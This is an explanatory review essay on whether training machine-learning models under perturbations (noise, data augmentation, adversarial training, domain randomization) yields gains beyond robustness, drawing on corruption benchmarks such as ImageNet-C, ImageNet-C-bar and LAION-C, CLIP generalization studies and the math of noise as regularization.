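# Whether training under perturbation improves models beyond robustness

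## What it means to benefit from a disturbance

A machine-learning model is usually less accurate on inputs that differ from the examples it was trained on. One common remedy is to disturb the model deliberately during training. Engineers add noise to photographs, rotate or crop them, search for the small changes that increase the model's error most, or train a robot's controller in a simulator whose lighting and friction vary from run to run. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a model's inputs, environment or internal values, in either training or testing. Perturbation training is any training that includes perturbations.

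Training under perturbation often helps a model withstand the perturbations it was trained on. It is less clear whether such training also raises accuracy on ordinary data, raises accuracy on changes absent from training, or helps the model recover faster from the next disturbance. Evidence for one of these benefits does not establish the others.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a change in the data or environment between a model's training and its later use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$ and classifies shifts by what changes in the relation between the features $x$ (such as the pixels of an image) and the label $y$ (the correct answer).

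- In a covariate shift the features change and the link from features to labels, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. A classifier that learned from daylight photographs of cats now sees cats at dusk.
- In a label shift the labels change in frequency, while examples of each label look as they did before. A disease becomes more common, but each case looks the same on a scan.
- In a concept shift the link itself changes, so that the same input has a new correct answer. A model whose training ended before 2023 may say that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, when the answer has become Inter Miami.

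Perturbation training mostly addresses covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. A blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so the engineer can train on the new image with the old label. Blurring can't teach a model that a fact has changed, such as which club Messi plays for after a transfer.

### How models train under perturbation

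The simplest perturbation is random noise, which is added to the pixels or sensor readings before training while the label stays the same. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, classes sensor noise as a natural perturbation and also lists invalid data from failing sensors and malicious changes to an image. It includes disturbances inside the model too, such as slight changes to its computed weights when engineers move it onto its final hardware.

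Data augmentation creates new training examples by transforming old ones in ways that should leave the label unchanged. A flip or a small rotation often works for images, but text is harder. Easy Data Augmentation, which replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random, helped small text classifiers. However, Yang and colleagues report that it often lowers the performance of large language models across most tasks, which they attribute to changes in word frequency and damage to the text's long-range structure. The edits can also change the correct label. For example, deleting "not" from a film review may reverse its verdict.

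Adversarial training replaces chance with a search for the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a min-max objective:

$$W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; W_{\theta}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs are drawn from. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and $W_{\theta}(x,y)$ is the largest loss the attacker can cause on the example $(x,y)$.

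The first line is the inner problem, the attack, which finds the allowed $\delta$ that maximizes the loss on each example. The second line is the outer problem, the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of these worst losses. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it. They start from a random point in $\mathcal{S}$, take repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pull the result back whenever it leaves $\mathcal{S}$. The model then trains on the perturbed example as if it were ordinary data.

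The method's guarantee covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in the set, no allowed attack can succeed. Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by no more than a small fixed amount, which excludes fog, rotation and most other changes that affect images taken outdoors. Delseny and colleagues note more generally that "small" has no meaning until an analyst chooses how to measure it, and that good measures are very hard to design for data with as many dimensions as an image.

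The remaining approach disturbs the environment. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a detector only in simulation so that a robot could locate objects on a real table. For each training image they randomized the camera's position, the number and placement of the lights, the clutter on the table, the noise in the image and the texture of every surface. The textures were deliberately unrealistic flat colours, gradients and checker patterns. They hypothesized that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look to the model like one more variation. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. When the researchers varied these factors one at a time, the result depended at least somewhat on all of them except the image noise, so perturbations are not interchangeable even within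 one training method.

Randomizing the simulated physics is not always enough. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes four-legged robots for which engineers first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents, which complete tasks by calling software tools. Their disturbed environment contains typing errors in the user's request, decoy tools that share a name with the right one, and misleading tool descriptions. They excluded from training all failures that occur while a tool is running, such as timeouts and server errors.

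### Stress tests and corruption benchmarks

A stress test exposes a system to difficult or unusual conditions to find its failures. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) distinguishes three kinds. A stratified test splits ordinary test data by some feature, such as patients' skin type, and compares the scores. A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specified way. A contrastive test modifies a single input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Such tests are necessary because, as the paper shows, models with the same accuracy on ordinary data can behave very differently under stress, even when their training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices.

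ImageNet-C is a widely used shifted test. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and wrote programs for 15 types of corruption. These fall into four categories:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
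- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five levels of severity, for 75 corruptions in all. The categories correspond roughly to perturbation families, which are groups of perturbations that arise from the same kind of process.

Scoring has to allow for the fact that fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption type $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older image classifier that serves as the yardstick:

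$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 percent, and lower is better. A companion measure, the relative mean corruption error, first subtracts each classifier's error on clean images, so it measures only how much performance falls. The two measures can rank networks differently. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has a mean corruption error of 76.7 percent but a relative one of 105.0 percent, which means that it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images but loses slightly more accuracy when images are corrupted.

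Hendrycks and Dietterich specify that networks should not train on the benchmark's corruptions, and they supply four extra types for tuning, one per category, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. This rule keeps the test a held-out shift, meaning one that played no part in training the model or tuning its settings. Whether a shift is held out depends on the model's history as much as on the test. Foggy images, for example, are a held-out shift only for a network that was not trained or tuned on them. Held-out shifts also vary in how unfamiliar they are. A network tuned on speckle noise and tested on Gaussian noise faces a new type of corruption from a known category, which is a much weaker test than a new category would be.

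Artificial tests can also misrepresent how models perform under real conditions. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports on medical classifiers trained on images from one group of scanners and tested on images from another. On one dataset, the classifiers scored higher on the unfamiliar scanners, but classical perturbation tests did not reflect this increase.

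### Three meanings of "gain"

Any claim of benefit needs a fair comparison with a matched baseline, which is the same model trained with equal data, compute and tuning effort but without the perturbations. Relative to that baseline, "gains beyond robustness" can mean three things.

Benefiting from a disturbance can mean higher clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary test data with no perturbation or shift. If clean accuracy rises, the perturbations have helped the model learn the task itself.

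It can mean higher scores on held-out shifts. The measure here is the transfer gain, the model's score on held-out shifts minus the matched baseline's score on the same shifts. A positive transfer gain does not require any clean gain, and it may come with a clean loss. (Effective robustness is a stricter measure, which counts only accuracy beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict.)

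Benefiting from a disturbance can also mean improving faster with repeated exposure. In *Preparing for Black Swans*, Jin (2024) asks whether designers can build systems that thrive because of their stressors. This property is called antifragility, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for gaining from disturbance, where a robust system would only withstand it. A single test score cannot reveal antifragility, because it involves change over a series of disturbances. A model that needs 1,000 new examples to recover from each disturbance, however many it has already been through, is only resilient. If it needs 1,000 after the first, 600 after the second and 300 after the third, it has become better at recovering.

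### A worked example

The table gives invented scores, in percent correct, for a matched baseline and four other models. P, Q and R are versions of the baseline that trained on one perturbation. S is a weaker model, included for comparison.

| Model | Clean data | Trained perturbation | Held-out shift | Drop, clean to held-out | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | 80 | 50 | 40 | 40 | – |
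| P | 76 | 68 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Q | 76 | 68 | 46 | 30 | +6 |
| R | 82 | 68 | 46 | 36 | +6 |
| S | 60 | – | 40 | 20 | 0 |

P shows only protection. It gains 18 points on the perturbation it was trained on, loses 4 points on clean data, and matches the baseline on the held-out shift. Q also loses 4 points on clean data, but it shows transfer because it scores 6 points above the baseline on the held-out shift. If inputs are a mixture of clean data and the held-out shift, Q is more accurate than the baseline only when the shift makes up more than 40 percent of them. R improves on both the held-out shift and clean data, so it is more accurate than the baseline on any such mixture.

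S has the smallest drop of the five models, half that of the baseline, but only because it starts from a lower score. It scores 20 points worse than the baseline on clean data and no better on the held-out shift. Ranking the models by drop alone would therefore make S look the most robust. It would also make P and R look equal, since both fall by 36 points, although R scores 6 points higher on both clean data and the held-out shift.

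The same problem appears in real results. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, runtime failures lowered the accuracy of the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 17.4 points and that of the larger Qwen3-14B by 25.0 points. The small model's accuracy fell less, but under those failures it was still right less often, 34.4 percent of the time compared with 49.9 percent for the larger model.

Their training experiment nearly fits the pattern of transfer without a clean loss. On runtime failures, which were left out of training, the agent with clean training scored about 32 percent and the agent with perturbation training about 41 percent. Their clean accuracy was 63.8 and 64.3 percent, respectively. But with only 199 clean test items, each clean figure is uncertain by about plus or minus 6.5 points, so a clean loss the size of Q's or a clean gain the size of R's could easily go undetected.

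A further run distinguishes protection from transfer on a single test. An agent trained on typing errors and decoy tools, but not on misleading descriptions, improved its accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. When a training set of the same size included misleading descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3 percent. Training on other disturbances therefore helped, but direct practice produced nearly three times the gain.

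### Where the views divide

One view is that perturbation training produces models like P, protected only against disturbances that resemble those used in training. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, describe training on the anticipated shift as a standard approach, and cite a case in which protecting a model against JPEG compression significantly reduced its ordinary accuracy. A second view is that perturbation training produces models like Q or even R, because disturbance changes what the model learns. Yang and colleagues hold that adversarial training smooths the boundaries between a model's possible answers, and that smoother boundaries also help on unseen data. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, call for a system that keeps meeting controlled disturbances after deployment and gets stronger with each, which goes beyond both of these outcomes. As of 2021,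 Delseny and colleagues knew of no AI model that was antifragile. The three views differ on how far the effect of a perturbation extends beyond its own family, and on whether the benefit keeps growing after training ends.

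## The case that training protects only against what it resembles

On the narrowest of these views, a network can handle a perturbation it never trained on because that perturbation changes images in much the same way as one it did train on, even if the two have different names and code. If this is right, researchers should find that the transfer gain shrinks as test perturbations become less like the training ones, and disappears when nothing in training resembles the test perturbation.

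### Networks that trained on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues provided strong early evidence in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They trained nine networks of the same design, ResNet-50, to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. One network trained on ordinary colour photographs. Each of the other eight trained on a single kind of distortion: greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which scrambles the positions of an image's wave components), rotation, or one of two kinds of pixel noise. They then tested every network on every distortion.

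Each network far outperformed human volunteers on the distortion it was trained on, wherever human scores existed. On the other distortions, it did slightly better than the network trained on ordinary photographs in a few cases and worse in others.

A network trained on either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (one in 16, or 6.25 percent) on the other. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed bounds, to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white. This was the most surprising result, because both look like static to a person.

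Training on a wider variety of conditions did not help networks handle noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on every condition except one of the two kinds of noise. These networks did well on all eight conditions they had trained on, so they had enough capacity. On the noise left out of training they scored 11 to 14 percent, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent.

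Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion improved on a few distortions that were not in their training. This may be transfer, but these networks also trained for twice as long, and a network trained on uniform noise alone improved with the longer schedule too. Without a baseline matched for training time, the longer training explains the gain just as well as the extra distortion does.

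### How to measure resemblance

Later training methods did raise scores on held-out corruptions. AugMix, for example, applies chains of simple transformations to copies of an image and blends the results. It cut a standard network's error on ImageNet-C from 58.1 to 49.2 percent. Researchers who tested such methods usually followed Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule and removed from training any transformation that also appeared in the benchmark, so the improvement looked like transfer to new corruptions.

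Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this rule is too weak. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each network trained on one basic type of transformation, with several transformed copies of each image overlaid. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. Networks trained on geometric transformations, such as small shifts, did much better than the baseline, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The likely reason is that overlaid shifted copies of a picture look blurred, so the geometric networks had seen blurred images in training even though motion blur was left out.

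To find out how general this was, Mintun and colleagues calculated in four steps how closely a set of augmentations resembles a corruption.

1. Train a classifier on ordinary images, and take the values in its last hidden layer as a description $\hat{f}(x)$ of an image $x$.
2. Describe a transformation $t$ by how much it moves those values, averaged over a fixed sample of images: $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)]$.
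3. Average $f(c)$ over 100 random versions $c$ of the test corruption, which gives the corruption's central point.
4. Draw 100,000 transformations from the training method, call this set $\mathbb{A}$, and record the distance from the central point to the nearest of them.

The result is the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a\in\mathbb{A}} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\|$$

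The formula uses the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because networks learn well from rare examples. In one trial, networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur were tested on impulse noise. Their error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training had fallen almost to zero. A method can therefore prepare a network for a corruption even if its augmentations only occasionally resemble that corruption.

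They then trained a network on each of the 512 combinations of nine basic transformations and compared distance with error. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR version of ImageNet-C. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur but only 0.27 for brightness, so the measure misses some kinds of similarity.

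Such a correlation could have another cause, because combinations with more transformations come closer to more corruptions but might also train better networks for some unrelated reason. A second experiment makes that less likely. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on small fixed subsets of AugMix's own transformations. The subsets differed only in their distance from the test corruptions. Networks trained on about 100 of the nearest transformations did slightly better than those trained with full AugMix, which draws some five million in a training run. Training on the farthest ones left accuracy about five points lower.

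### Testing on dissimilar corruptions

If augmentations improve results on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, the gains should be smaller on a benchmark with different corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built such a benchmark, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ ("C-bar"), by writing 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. These include plasma noise, a checkerboard of blocked-out squares, sparkles, and the ripples of light seen through water. The team matched the benchmark's difficulty to that of ImageNet-C for an ordinarily trained network, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

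The table gives error rates in percent. The last two columns show the baseline's error minus each method's error, so the final column is the transfer gain on the dissimilar corruptions.

| Method | What it does to training images | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | default augmentation only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | applies a learned mix of common edits | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
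| Stylized-ImageNet | repaints them in other visual styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | adds noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | blends chains of simple edits | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | adds noise learned by an adversary | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | alters a network's representation of them | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | combines both | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

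Every method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian lost the most. It had nearly matched AugMix on ImageNet-C but kept only about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about three fifths. Patch Gaussian adds one kind of noise, and ImageNet-C contains several corruptions that resemble it. On the CIFAR version of the new benchmark, Patch Gaussian raised the error on colour fringing from 42.9 to 59.5 percent.

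Five other networks, whose robustness comes mainly from architecture or large training sets, did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions, so these corruptions are not simply harder. One small vision transformer had a lower error on C-bar (41.1 percent) than on ImageNet-C (44.5 percent).

The narrow view does not predict the gains that remain. Every method still beat the baseline on C-bar, and the strongest combination did so by 9.4 points. The last three rows of the table are less secure, because other groups trained those networks with settings that don't match the baseline's. A defender of the view can argue that about 85 percent of the total gain for DeepAugment with AugMix comes from three of the ten corruptions (blue noise, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves), all of which cover the image with a repeating or grainy pattern. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue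 noise is conceptually close to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, even though their measure placed it far away. On the checkerboard and the two sparkle corruptions, the same network barely differed from the baseline.

If critics can defend the view by finding a likeness after every success, no result could count against it. The view is testable only if researchers measure likeness before they see the scores, as was done with C-bar, and accept the outcome even where the measure seems to have failed. Mintun and colleagues draw the moderate conclusion that networks do generalize within a class of similar transformations, so a broad enough mixture may cover many corruptions that nobody has listed.

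### Benchmarks that the web has made familiar

Until about 2020, researchers could say with some confidence what a vision model had trained on. ImageNet contains mostly clean photographs, so fog and pixelation were new to a network trained only on ImageNet. Many later models trained on LAION, a family of datasets containing hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures. They argue that ImageNet-C is no longer a held-out shift for models trained on such data. A high score might mean that a model generalizes well, or only that it trained on similar images.

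Their replacement benchmark applies six artificial distortions, each at five levels of intensity:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small tiles, each a different picture of about the right colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal segments and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
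- Stickers pastes patches of other images over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Li and colleagues give two reasons to think that the distortions in LAION-C are less familiar to models than those in ImageNet-C. First, they measured each benchmark's distance from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images in the features of a trained network. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Second, they tested 58 vision models, whose scores clustered near the top on ImageNet-C but were lower and far more spread out on LAION-C. The second reason is weaker, because a test can be hard for reasons other than novelty. Stickers at full intensity hide about 92 percent of the object, which would be difficult for any model, however often it had trained on such images.

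Language models raise the same problem, since a reworded test question is in effect a perturbed copy of the original. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded versions of benchmark questions. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of problems in CodeForces, which come from programming contests. Standard filters mostly detect matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates. Mintun and colleagues found the same failure in images, where developers excluded exact matches but kept near matches.

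Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how far the benefit of such duplicates spreads. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles. That control is imperfect, because the model scored near chance on the detective puzzles throughout. Training on text that was only similar in topic to MuSR barely changed the score, so in this case the training items had to share the structure of the test problems.

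### Distortions that models handle better than people

LAION-C would be a poor test if its distortions destroyed all the information in an image. To rule that out, Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions applied. Its average accuracy over the six rose from 57 to 88 percent. On stickers it rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent, and on vertical lines from 51.2 to 93.6 percent.

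These gains show that the task is solvable, but they are not evidence of transfer, because the model was tested on new pictures with the same six distortions it had trained on. To measure transfer, an experimenter would have to train on five of the distortions and test on the sixth, as Geirhos and colleagues did with noise. The researchers say they ran the experiment only to find out how much usable signal remained, and they ask others not to train on the benchmark.

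The same paper contains the best reply to the narrow view. Li and colleagues showed distorted images to 19 people in 11,400 trials. Each person had 2.5 seconds to look at an image and two more seconds to choose among 16 categories. In 2018, people had easily beaten networks at most tests of this kind. In this study, the best models matched or beat the best human scores on distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models and for the human participants.

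| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Geometric | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet-21k) | 46.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 36.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
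| Best human | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

Of the last two vision transformers in the table, the one trained on ImageNet-21k, a curated collection, scored almost 11 points higher than the one trained on LAION. If exposure to web images mattered most, the LAION model should have scored higher. The two models also used different patch sizes and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. It does suggest that a model's design and training method can matter more than the amount of web data it was trained on.

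The lead of EVA-G, the top model, comes from half of the benchmark. It scored below the best human result on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images, and far above it on the other three categories. Two of those three, geometric shapes and stickers, cover parts of the picture. EVA-G's training included masked image modelling, in which a network fills in hidden patches of an image. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why such models cope so well with covered objects. Masking would then count as perturbation training that resembles the test. The scores on stickers fit the suggestion. The four listed classifiers from the EVA and BEiT families, which use masking, scored between 34.6 and 53.4 percent, while no other classifier on the list scored above 24.6 percent.

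The two BEiT models scored below 12 percent on geometric shapes, worse than much older networks. Training with hidden patches seems to have prepared them for pasted patches but not for pasted shapes, which fits the view that training protects only against what it resembles. That view doesn't explain why EVA-G scored 81 percent on the same distortion.

High scores may also come from cues that a distortion leaves untouched. Li and colleagues think models probably use the background, for example by recognising a boat hidden under stickers from the strip of water at the edge of the picture. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's, which suggests that the models relied on different evidence. Such a model would be robust to stickers without having learned anything general about covered objects, and it would fail to recognise a boat in a car park.

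*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) separates this explanation from exposure to the test material during training. It tested eight large language models on whether one sentence follows from another, with all the nouns deleted. On MNLI, an old and widely copied benchmark, the models that answered directly kept 36 to 70 percent of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, which was designed to be free of easy cues, they kept 14 to 29 percent. Memory of MNLI does not appear to explain the difference, because ANLI's source texts were more common than MNLI's in the training data that the researchers could inspect, and models were no more robust on items whose text had appeared in training.

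They then wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen before. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style, where a word such as "not" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, than on items written without such cues. When the researchers deleted function words instead, the advantage reversed. The models had been robust to the loss of nouns because the answer could be predicted from the remaining words.

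### Whether exposure is enough

CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, is the best-studied case of a model that may have seen images like its test images during training. It does unusually well on sketches and paintings of objects, and its training data contain many of both. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) removed every training image that was more similar to a set of test sketches than ImageNet's images are, about 8.3 million of 200 million, and retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A model with ImageNet's level of similarity to the sketches and the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score about 14 percent. Near-copies of the test sketches therefore explained little of CLIP's accuracy on them.

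The following year, a largely overlapping team found a gap in that argument. The earlier filter had removed sketches that looked like particular test images but left in millions of other drawings and paintings. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to tell photographs from artistic renditions and used it to assemble 57 million images that were almost all photographs. CLIP models trained on these images scored 17.8 percent on renditions. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score to 40.8 percent and hardly changed accuracy on photographs, so more than half of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings had come from training on drawings.

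The two results are compatible. Training on a drawing of a cat can help a model recognize a drawing of a dog, even when the two images differ in detail. Most of the improvement came from exposure to the style, and little of it from exposure to the particular test images. The equivalent in perturbation training is a model that improves on perturbations from the same family as those it trained on.

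In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size and tested them on sketches of a fixed set of objects. Accuracy was 19.5 percent with photographs alone, 30.1 percent with paintings, clip art and other styles added but no sketches, and 44.3 percent with sketches of the tested objects added as well. The other styles therefore accounted for about 11 of the 25 points between the lowest and highest results. This gain contradicts the strict form of the narrow view, but it is smaller than the gain from direct exposure to sketches.

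More exposure did not always help. When the training data included sketches of some objects but not of those in the test, accuracy was 28.1 percent, slightly lower than with no sketches at all. The model may have learned that any sketch must show one of the objects it had seen sketched in training. When Kempf and colleagues replaced these sketches with drawings of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9 percent.

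The models failed on quickdraw images, which are crude doodles made in a few strokes, no matter how many other styles they had trained on. Kempf and colleagues found that where transfer worked well, pictures of the same object in different styles produced similar activity in the network's middle layers. Doodles shared much less of that activity with the other styles, so what the models had learned from paintings and clip art was of little use for recognizing them.

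## The case that perturbations improve what a model learns

Perturbation training may do more than prepare a model for particular disturbances. A model trained on noisy inputs has to give nearly the same answer when an input changes slightly, which makes the function it computes smoother. A smoother function might also cope with changes that look nothing like the training noise.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

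For small random noise, a short calculation shows where the smoothness comes from. Take a model $f$ with a single numerical output, an input $x$ and a correct value $y$, and measure the error as $(f(x)-y)^2$. Now add a noise vector $\xi$ to the input, whose components are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Close to $x$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi^{\top}\nabla f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\top}H(x)\,\xi$$

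The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes as each input component changes, and the Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes themselves change. Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms that contain $\xi$ only once average to zero, and up to order $\sigma^2$ the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

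where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. The first term on the right is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input, so of two models that fit the data equally well, training on noise favours the flatter one.

The last term is awkward because it has no lower bound. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for training, the penalty reduces to one with only first derivatives. With squared error, the best prediction at any input is the average of the correct values there, so near the solution $f(x)-y$ averages to about zero and the last term drops out. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) reaches the same result by assuming that the model already fits its training points. The remaining penalty is a Tikhonov regularizer, a standard type that favours smooth solutions. Bishop suggested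 minimizing the penalized error directly as an alternative to adding noise.

An invented example shows how this penalty can produce transfer. A model estimates how far the temperature is from its average, using two thermometers that always agreed during training. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The squared gradient is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so training with noise favours using both thermometers equally. If the first thermometer later reads 2 degrees too high, the model with weights (1, 0) is wrong by 2 degrees and the model with equal weights by 1. Training with noise therefore halves the error in this case, even though a constant offset is unlike random noise. If both thermometers read 2 degrees too high, both models are wrong by 2 degrees.

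The penalty also biases the model's predictions toward the average. If the noise variance is a tenth of the temperature variance, the weights that minimize the noisy error are about 0.476 each. They add up to 0.952, so on clean readings the model underestimates every departure from the average by about 5 percent. Clean accuracy can still rise if the ordinary model had fitted chance patterns in a small training set, because fitting them usually requires a steep function, which the penalty discourages.

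The approximation has several limits. It assumes small noise, which is why *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) can neglect the third-order terms. Noise that is small for each pixel may not be small for the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value moves the image a total distance of about 3.9. (For a linear model such as the thermometer example, the formula is exact at any noise level, because there is no curvature.)

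The formula also averages over all possible noise, while a real training run uses a finite number of noisy copies. Even in the limit of many copies, noise can do more than add a penalty. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) proves for one class of models that noise is equivalent to a weighted penalty on the squared weights plus a change in the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The form of the penalty also depends on the loss. For a general loss, *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) gives the penalty as the trace of the loss's Hessian, which measures curvature and not just slope. The penalty acts only at the training points, so the function may be steep everywhere else.

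### The worst direction

Random noise penalizes sensitivity averaged over all directions, whereas adversarial training penalizes it in the direction that hurts most. If an attacker may change each input component by at most $\epsilon$, the largest loss is, to first order,

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that moves every component of the input by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Training against it therefore adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes.

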